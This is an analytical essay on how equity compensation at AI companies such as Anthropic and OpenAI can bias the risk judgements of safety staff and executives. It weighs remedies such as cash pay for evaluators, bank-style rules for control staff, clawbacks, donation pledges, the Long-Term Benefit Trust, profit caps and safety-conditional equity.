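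Giving equity away has a less obvious effect on staff's willingness to accept risk. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Staff hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter and get a one-to-one match, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. An early employee with $10 million of vested shares could therefore send $20 million to charity by giving up $5 million.

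A donor like this has less to gain personally from a release, but may also have less reason to be cautious. A charity that buys malaria nets can probably use a second $10 million about as well as the first, so a donor focused on how much the charity receives should care mostly about the average outcome. In the earlier example, that would raise the acceptable risk of failure from 8.3% towards 20.8%. Nobody seems to have tested whether people with large pledges accept more risk for this reason.

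### Staff against their overseers

Equity can also make staff side with the company in a dispute with the directors, trustees, regulators or elected government meant to restrain it. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Most of its employees are investors too.

If a regulator stopped Anthropic from releasing its next model and the shares fell 10% from the $83 offer price, staff would lose about $23 billion, based on CNBC's estimate of $232 billion for their total stake. That is an average of $4.4 million per employee, or closer to $1.8 million for ordinary staff if the estimate includes the founders. Some would support the regulator anyway, but employees with different jobs and opinions would all have the same financial reason to oppose the decision. Similarly, soldiers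 and generals in Myanmar could both lose income if a civilian government broke up the army's companies.

OpenAI's staff had a shared interest of this kind when they campaigned to restore Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, now also have votes on limited matters through Class E shares, which have no economic value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a September report that described these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

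Zvi also notes that employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This makes them less likely to vote just to get richer. But someone who has promised a fortune to a cause they care about may fight hard to protect that fortune, and may feel more justified than someone protecting their own money.

Staff have power mostly because executives can't run the company without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the same point about political leaders. People who try to seize power have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government working, so they fail if enough of them refuse. An AI company's chief executive similarly needs people to train, test and sell a model. If those people own a lot of equity, refusing to help with a profitable release costs them money, which could make them a weaker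 check on the chief executive.

Equity gives staff a common interest in the company's value, which isn't the same as loyalty to whoever runs it. If an executive wanted to release a model that most researchers expected to ruin the company, the researchers' shares would give them a financial reason to stop the release. They would have the same reason to oppose anyone else who threatened the company's value, however careful that person was. Similarly, Egypt's generals may have removed Hosni Mubarak partly to protect their businesses.

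Shared beliefs may tie staff to a company more strongly than money does. A columnist, in an article carried by NDTV, writes that former Anthropic employees found it hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk when talking to colleagues. These are anonymous accounts in an opinion piece, but they suggest a loyalty that would survive if the company paid everyone in cash instead of equity. Staff who believe their company is humanity's best hope could resist a regulator on principle.

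### Staff can resign

A soldier who deserts a posting can go to prison, whereas an AI employee who quits loses some unvested equity. The employee can also refuse an assignment without facing a court martial. Equity is therefore a much weaker form of control than a stake backed by military law, even when the equity is worth far more.

Staff can also take their skills to a competitor. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Jan Leike announced his move to Anthropic in the same month he quit OpenAI. An army officer rarely has a comparable choice, because the only other employers in his profession are foreign armies and his country's enemies. The prospect of another job should make AI staff more willing to object. It also helps explain why AI companies give out so much equity, since they can't order people to stay as an army can.

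Researchers who leave an AI company don't always make the industry safer. If the most worried ones move to another AI company, their old employer loses the people most likely to object to its next release. The new employer will usually pay them in equity too, giving them a financial interest in its growth, and they may hold shares in both companies.

Finally, an army can defeat its overseers by force, as in Egypt and Myanmar. AI staff who object to a regulator's decision can resign, lobby or go to court, but a government willing to enforce its laws can still stop the release.

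## How could safety staff and executives be paid differently?

A financial stake can lead someone to accept a danger they see, sincerely underestimate a danger, or keep quiet about one. AI companies and their critics have tried or suggested several changes to pay and control, but most help with only one or two of these problems.

| Option | Problem it mainly addresses | Main cost | How people could get round it |
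|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pay for risk evaluators | Risk-taking and silence, belief less so | Cash, and perhaps less influence over colleagues | Keeping old shares, or cash bonuses that follow the share price |
| Bank rules for control staff | Risk-taking and silence | A separate process for setting pay | Allowances that work like bonuses |
| Deferral and clawback | Risk-taking | Higher pay, to make up for the wait | Higher salaries, narrow grounds for taking pay back |
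| Donation pledges | Risk-taking for personal gain | The company's matching gifts | Giving late |
| Interview question about money | Risk-taking, through who gets hired | Some honest applicants | Rehearsed answers |
| Trustees without stock | Risk-taking by executives | Slower decisions | Dissolving the trust |
| Profit caps | Risk-taking | Harder fundraising and hiring | Profits from other sources, or removing the cap |
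| Equity that pays only after safe outcomes | Risk-taking | Larger awards and long disputes | Hiding incidents or defining them narrowly |

### Cash for risk evaluators

In 2024 a contributor to an online forum proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash instead of equity. The contributor argued that almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger stands to lose a great deal of money by doing so, and that a company could remove this conflict of interest for a small group without changing how it pays anyone else.

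The cost of replacing equity looks manageable. People discussing the proposal put a mid-level engineer's or researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity would cost roughly $600 million a year for 1,000 such employees, but only about $57 million for a company with 100 risk evaluators. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, according to Zvi.

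These figures use equity's value on the day the company grants it. An evaluator who chose cash in 2023 would have missed the gains that made many colleagues rich, and the next good candidate might refuse the job or ask to transfer to a team that gets shares. The company could offer a cash bonus that rises with the share price, but that would recreate the conflict of interest.

Changing evaluators' future pay also leaves them with the shares they already own. To remove that stake, the company would have to buy the shares back or make evaluators sell them, and the sale could leave evaluators with a large tax bill. Other professions already restrict such stakes. American rules forbid auditors from owning any shares in a company they audit, and a federal employee with more than $15,000 of a listed company's shares generally can't work on a case involving that company. Hill estimates that the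 median Anthropic employee holds more than 600 times that amount.

Cash pay would help most with risk-taking and silence, because an evaluator would no longer lose money when the company cancelled a release, or forfeit unvested shares by resigning. It would probably do less about mistaken beliefs, since advisers paid a fixed fee in the company-sale experiment were biased too. Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, doubts in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers. Saunders wants at least some people without a conflict of interest to take part in any decision that risks a disaster.

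### Would anyone listen to an evaluator without shares?

One reply to the proposal was that evaluators should own shares because a warning would then cost them money. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is credible because the person loses something by doing it. If cancelling a release would lower the share price by 10%, an evaluator with $10 million of stock who recommends cancelling it would lose $1 million, so colleagues can infer that the evaluator probably means it.

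The argument is sound for the warnings that evaluators give, but it leaves out the dangerous releases they don't warn about. Suppose that 100 of a company's next 1,000 releases are dangerous. Suppose also that evaluators paid in cash raise the alarm over 90 of them, and over 270 of the 900 safe ones because they lose no money by raising a false alarm. Evaluators with shares are more reluctant to raise the alarm, so they raise only 45 false alarms but catch only 60 of the dangerous releases.

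| Evaluators' pay | Dangerous releases caught | False alarms | Chance that a warning is right | Dangerous releases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 90 | 270 | 25% | 10 |
| Shares | 60 | 45 | 57% | 40 |

In this invented example, evaluators who hold shares give more believable warnings than evaluators paid in cash, but they let four times as many dangerous models through without a warning. Paying evaluators in cash is much safer if executives investigate every warning, but cash-paid evaluators achieve nothing if executives ignore any warning that is only 25% likely to be right.

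Another point in the reply was that engineers may accept bad news from an evaluator in the same position as they are, but resent it from someone who looks like an outsider with nothing to lose. This matters because staff can overturn a decision they reject, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

Defenders of cash pay answered that a company should decide in advance what it will do if a model fails a test, so that its response doesn't depend on who reports the failure or what reporting it cost them. The person who had raised the objection agreed with this ideal but doubted that real companies come close to it, partly because such rules are hard to write for dangers nobody has seen yet. That person still concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

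Owning shares may also make an evaluator's warning less believable to people outside the company. Many people suspect that AI companies call their products dangerous to make them sound powerful, and an evaluator with a large stake can't easily show that their warning has a different motive. An evaluator without shares can still signal sincerity by giving up their job, as Jacob Coxon did, though each employee can send a company that signal only once.

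### Carlsmith and Karnofsky on their own stakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the dangers of AI, left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. He thought that technology like Anthropic's had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. When a critic asked why he was comfortable taking equity, he replied that the conflict of interest was real, and that it could both bias his judgement and give him a financial reason to prefer something worse for the world.

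Carlsmith accepted the equity anyway, "for now". He wanted to give some of the money away, and he cared about security, helping his family, perhaps having children, and being free to choose or fund his own work later. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, and said he might give up the stake if his role or the situation changed. He added that refusing shares wouldn't make him independent, because an employee can also fear losing a cash salary.

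He was less sure what companies should do in general. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would avoid the conflict. But if companies withheld equity without replacing it, safety staff would earn much less than the people building more capable models, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to choose that work instead.

The obvious weakness in Carlsmith's plan to reconsider is that he decides whether the equity has biased him. Another Anthropic employee told the same critic that the value of the shares hardly ever came to mind when arguing for something that would cost the company money. That employee thought colleagues' opinions and a secure, high-status job were much stronger influences. The employee may be right on both points, but the advisers in the company-sale experiment badly misjudged their own bias.

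In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, moved to a think tank to work on AI risk. A reader asked whether he and his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, would sell their stake, suggesting that he might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development.

In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky answered that his wife had no immediate plan to sell all of her equity. He wrote that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that selling wouldn't make him impartial because he would still be married to the president of an AI company. He added that he had publicly said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that most of what he advocated would tend to lower the shares' value. He left readers to decide how much weight to give the conflict. He has since joined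 Anthropic himself.

The argument about marriage is right but incomplete, because selling would leave the personal tie in place but remove a stake worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. The argument about votes is weaker now than it was in 2024. Since the listing, the founders' control has come mainly from a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no right to profits, according to NDTV Profit. A founder could therefore sell or give away a fortune in shares and still keep most of their influence. Readers may also struggle to weigh the conflict, as people did in the coin-jar experiment.

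### How banks pay control staff

Banks have long employed people to restrain colleagues who earn more by taking risks. After the 2008 crisis, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, central banks and finance ministries, issued its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The principles call for control staff (risk, compliance and audit employees) to be independent and have enough authority. They also call for banks to set these employees' pay independently of the business areas they oversee, and high enough to reflect the importance of the job.

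European Union law requires banks to pay control staff according to how well those staff meet the objectives of their own function, and a board committee must directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers. The European Banking Authority's guidelines add that most of control staff's pay should be fixed, and warn against tying their bonuses to business decisions they took part in, such as approving a new product. An AI company that followed the same rule couldn't give an evaluator a bonus for a successful launch.

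The rules don't ban shares, however. The head of a bank's risk department counts as someone who can affect the bank's risk, so at least half of any substantial bonus has to come in shares or similar instruments. The difference from an AI company is mainly in how much of total pay comes in shares. A risk manager with a €300,000 salary and a €90,000 bonus would get €45,000 in shares, about 12% of total pay, compared with about two-thirds for the engineers and researchers in the forum's estimate.

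Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether powerful risk officers reduce the risks banks take. They scored large American banks from 1995 to 2010 on the strength of their risk controls. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee had experienced directors and met often.

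Banks whose risk function scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, smaller losses on their shares' worst days, and better overall performance. The risk officers may not have caused all of this, since a cautious board might both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid bad mortgages. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by showing that a stronger risk function in one year went with lower risk in the next. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern among mortgage lenders, whose loans defaulted less often where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay.

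In both studies, high pay is a sign of power. Neither shows that the form of pay matters, and both suggest that an AI company would be wrong to remove evaluators' equity and give them too little in return. An evaluator who earns a third as much as the engineers may find it hard to stop their launch. Bank rules also depend on supervisors who can inspect and punish banks. Without such supervisors, an AI company could promise to pay its evaluators independently and then promote the agreeable ones.

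### Deferral and clawback

European rules also require a bank to hold back at least 40% of a risk-taker's bonus for at least four years, or 60% if the bonus is very large. The bank can cancel the part it held back if things go wrong, and can claw back money it has already paid.

Suppose a banker earns a bonus of €1 million from a product that has a 20% chance of failing within four years. If the bank defers €400,000 of the bonus, the banker's expected loss is €80,000, so the product is still well worth selling for the banker. A failure in the sixth year costs the banker nothing unless the bank can claw back the bonus.

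There is little evidence that deferral made banks safer. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan (2015), in *Bonus Caps, Deferrals and Bankers' Risk-Taking*, used data on American banks to model what different rules would have done before the crisis. They estimated that limiting bonuses to the size of the salary would have reduced risk-taking, while deferral would have had no significant effect. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, showed that a very strict deferral rule can backfire. People value money less when they have to wait for it, so rewarding care becomes more expensive for a bank, and the bank may accept less care as a result.

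Since 2014 the European Union has capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of salary, or 200% if shareholders agree. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found that banks made up for the cap by raising fixed pay, and that their risk-taking did not fall. Some banks introduced monthly allowances that they could change or withdraw, until the European Banking Authority ruled that most of these counted as bonuses. Britain abolished its cap in 2023.

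Performance targets can also weaken the effect of rules that cap bonuses or allow them to be cancelled after losses. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England in which people chose between safer and riskier investments. Participants took less risk under either rule, but the effect shrank when they had to reach a high target to earn any bonus.

Companies outside banking have used clawbacks too. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied American companies that adopted them voluntarily. Managers relied less on accounting entries to boost reported profits, which could trigger a clawback, and more on real business decisions that couldn't, such as cutting research spending. Total manipulation hardly changed.

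Large clawbacks usually follow a public scandal. The American bank Wells Fargo took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. By the time the bank acted, a regulator had fined it and Congress had questioned Stumpf.

Anthropic must already have a clawback policy because it is listed on Nasdaq. Under a rule that American regulators adopted in 2022, a listed company must recover executives' excess incentive pay if it has to correct its accounts. But the rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it leaves out salaries and shares that vest only with time. It also wouldn't recover any pay from an executive who released a dangerous model if the company's accounts were correct.

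An AI company could write a broader clawback for anyone who hid or ignored a failed test. This would address risk-taking and deliberate silence before a release, but not sincere mistakes. The company could also use the clawback against employees who criticise it. Saunders points out that under OpenAI's old exit terms, the company could have fired a dissenting member of its internal safety group and then used the person's vested equity to stop them from telling the public or the government. A clawback would be safer if an independent body decided when to apply it and if criticising the company were never grounds for it.

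### Donations and the interview question

AI companies rely more on the character and generosity of their staff than on rules of this kind. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company adds to shares that employees pledge to charity.

A pledge to donate wealth reduces what the donor can personally gain, but a founder who pledges 80% of a $20 billion stake still keeps $4 billion. If a release raised the share price by 10%, the founder would keep another $400 million.

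Matched gifts can make the share price matter more to a generous employee. In the earlier example, an employee with $10 million of shares pledges half, and charities receive $20 million. If a release then raises the share price by 10%, the employee gains $500,000 and the charities gain $2 million. If the employee values a dollar for malaria nets as much as a dollar for themselves, the release matters two and a half times as much to them as it did before the pledge. The pledge has therefore increased their conflict of interest, even though part of their motive is now charitable.

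The timing of a donation makes a large difference. Neither the donor nor the charity gains from the next launch if the charity receives the shares now and sells them, but both still gain if the donor only promises to give later. Some employees have made legally binding pledges but had few chances to sell, and critics worry that people who expect powerful AI within a few years are planning to give the money away too late. Donors can also keep control of shares they give away. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that now belong to donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes). The shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price.

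Donations could spread the conflict of interest beyond the company. Many of Anthropic's staff care about AI safety and may give to organisations that study or criticise AI companies. If those organisations came to depend on Anthropic stock, they would have a reason to worry about its price too.

Anthropic also tries to hire people who would accept a loss. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reports that applicants go through a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the interview hadn't always included the question.

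An applicant wrote on an anonymous website that they had said in the interview that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. It was probably honest, and a company that wants accurate reports from its staff has reason to value honesty.

Asking candidates in an interview whether they would put safety ahead of money is a weak test, because they can give the right answer without meaning it. According to Axios, some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching because an offer is worth so much more. A stronger test would be to offer new safety staff a choice between equity and cash of equal value. Someone who took the cash would be giving up a possible fortune, which reveals more than an interview answer, and would also start the job without that conflict of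 interest.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Another approach is to let staff keep their shares but give some control of the company to people who hold no shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

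The trust owns one special share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive or block a release itself. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop its release, or replace enough of them.

Those directors own stock. Outside directors receive most of their pay in shares, and a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering, according to Financial Express. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trustees, who have no stake, therefore choose directors who have one, though the directors' stakes are tiny next to the founders'. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement cheaply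 by paying those four directors in cash.

Shareholders can also dissolve the trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of them could change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. The founders could do this alone if their 50.1% counts towards that majority; otherwise they would need votes from employees or outside investors.

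Requiring all seven founders to agree protects the trust, because any one of them could save it by siding with the trustees. But each founder has about $20 billion at stake, and they have worked together for years. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the agreement that governs the trust was still not public in early October, and the company's charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust.

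Some experts think investors should be able to remove a trust like this. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare the trust to the independent directors Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever eventually gave the distributor permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried thinks OpenAI's board failed in a similar way when it dismissed Altman. He thinks trustees who know that investors can remove them will push for safety without going too far.

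That argument is convincing for ice cream but less convincing for catastrophes, because trustees who back down whenever shareholders would lose a lot of money will restrain the company only when shareholders would lose little. Still, Fried's examples show that formal power achieves little if staff, customers and investors refuse to accept how the trustees use it.

Trustees also need to be well informed. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that well-meaning outsiders may understand a technology less well than the founders who built it. They may also give in to whoever supplies the company's money and computing power if the company would otherwise fail. A trust can reduce risk-taking at the top, but it does nothing about an evaluator who honestly underestimates a danger or keeps quiet about it. It would do more if evaluators could report their results directly to the trustees.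 Zvi thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety.

### Profit caps

From 2019, OpenAI tried capping the profits that investors and employees could receive. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and later investors reportedly had lower caps. OpenAI presented the arrangement partly as a way to make staff and investors weigh safety against profit.

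In theory, a cap on shareholders' gains can greatly reduce the risk they accept. In the earlier example, the company is worth 95 after a delay and 120 after a successful release, and its shareholders accept a risk of up to 20.8%. If a cap stops their gains once the company is worth 100, a success brings them only 5 more than a delay, and the acceptable risk drops to 5%. A cap at 95 would leave them no reason to take any risk, while a cap above 120 would have no effect.

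Weiss uses a different example to show how a cap can discourage safety spending. Two shareholders own equal halves of a company worth $100 million, and both have to approve a new safety feature. The feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost. On average each half gains $2.5 million, so the shareholder without a cap says yes. The other shareholder's stake is capped at $50 million, so it gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. That is an average loss of $2.5 million, which gives this shareholder a reason to say no.

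Capping the payout from employees' equity near its current value makes them dislike any gamble, including a gamble on safety. That caution is mostly welcome when they are deciding whether to release a dangerous model. But the cap is hard to keep at the right level in a company whose value may double in a year.

Many investors can also profit in ways a cap doesn't limit. Weiss reports that deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. Such investors often want early access to technology or a customer for their computing services. In a survey of 79 corporate investment funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. Executives can have outside interests too. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Sam Altman owned shares.

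OpenAI's caps lasted about six years. In late 2024, investors made a $6.6 billion funding round conditional on the company changing its structure and removing their cap within two years. After restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI announced that all its shareholders owned ordinary stock that grows in value with the company. Renegotiable caps are weakest when a company is doing well and needs more money, which is also when the caps would start to affect behaviour.

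### Equity that pays only if nothing goes wrong

A company could instead leave staff's potential gains unlimited but make their shares depend on safety. One suggestion is "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and greatly improved the world. A more modest version would cancel an employee's shares if a model they had approved caused serious harm within, say, five years. Boards already attach unusual conditions to equity. For example, some awards to Anthropic's executives depended on the company's listing.

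The condition would matter most when, as in the earlier case, a release hurts outsiders but leaves the company worth 118. An ordinary shareholder should then release the model whatever the risk. If the harm also cancelled their shares, they would accept a risk of only 20.8%, the same as if the harm had destroyed the company.

That is a large improvement, but because nobody can lose more than all their shares, it is still about 40 times the risk that would suit society if the harm were 5,000. The condition also works only if investigators can trace the harm. If they succeed half the time, the acceptable risk rises to 41%.

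Such a scheme needs a definition of serious harm and someone independent to apply it. Transocean paid a bonus for a year in which 11 people died on its rig, which shows how badly a company's own safety measure can fail. The scheme might reduce risk-taking, but it would also give staff a new reason to conceal incidents, because one employee's report could wipe out a whole team's shares. Letting people who report a problem early keep their equity might prevent this. The company would also have to grant more shares, because staff would be less certain of keeping them.

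A participant in the discussion of cash pay suggested instead paying evaluators nothing until someone proves them right, and then giving them a huge prize. Others objected that only people with money of their own could afford the job, and that unpaid evaluators might be getting money from a party with its own agenda. It would also be hard to prove evaluators right, because a warning that stops a dangerous release also prevents the harm that would have confirmed it. Large rewards seem to have increased reports of healthcare fraud because a court could check the facts afterwards. An AI company could do something similar for smaller claims by paying for any fault that outside testers reproduce before launch.
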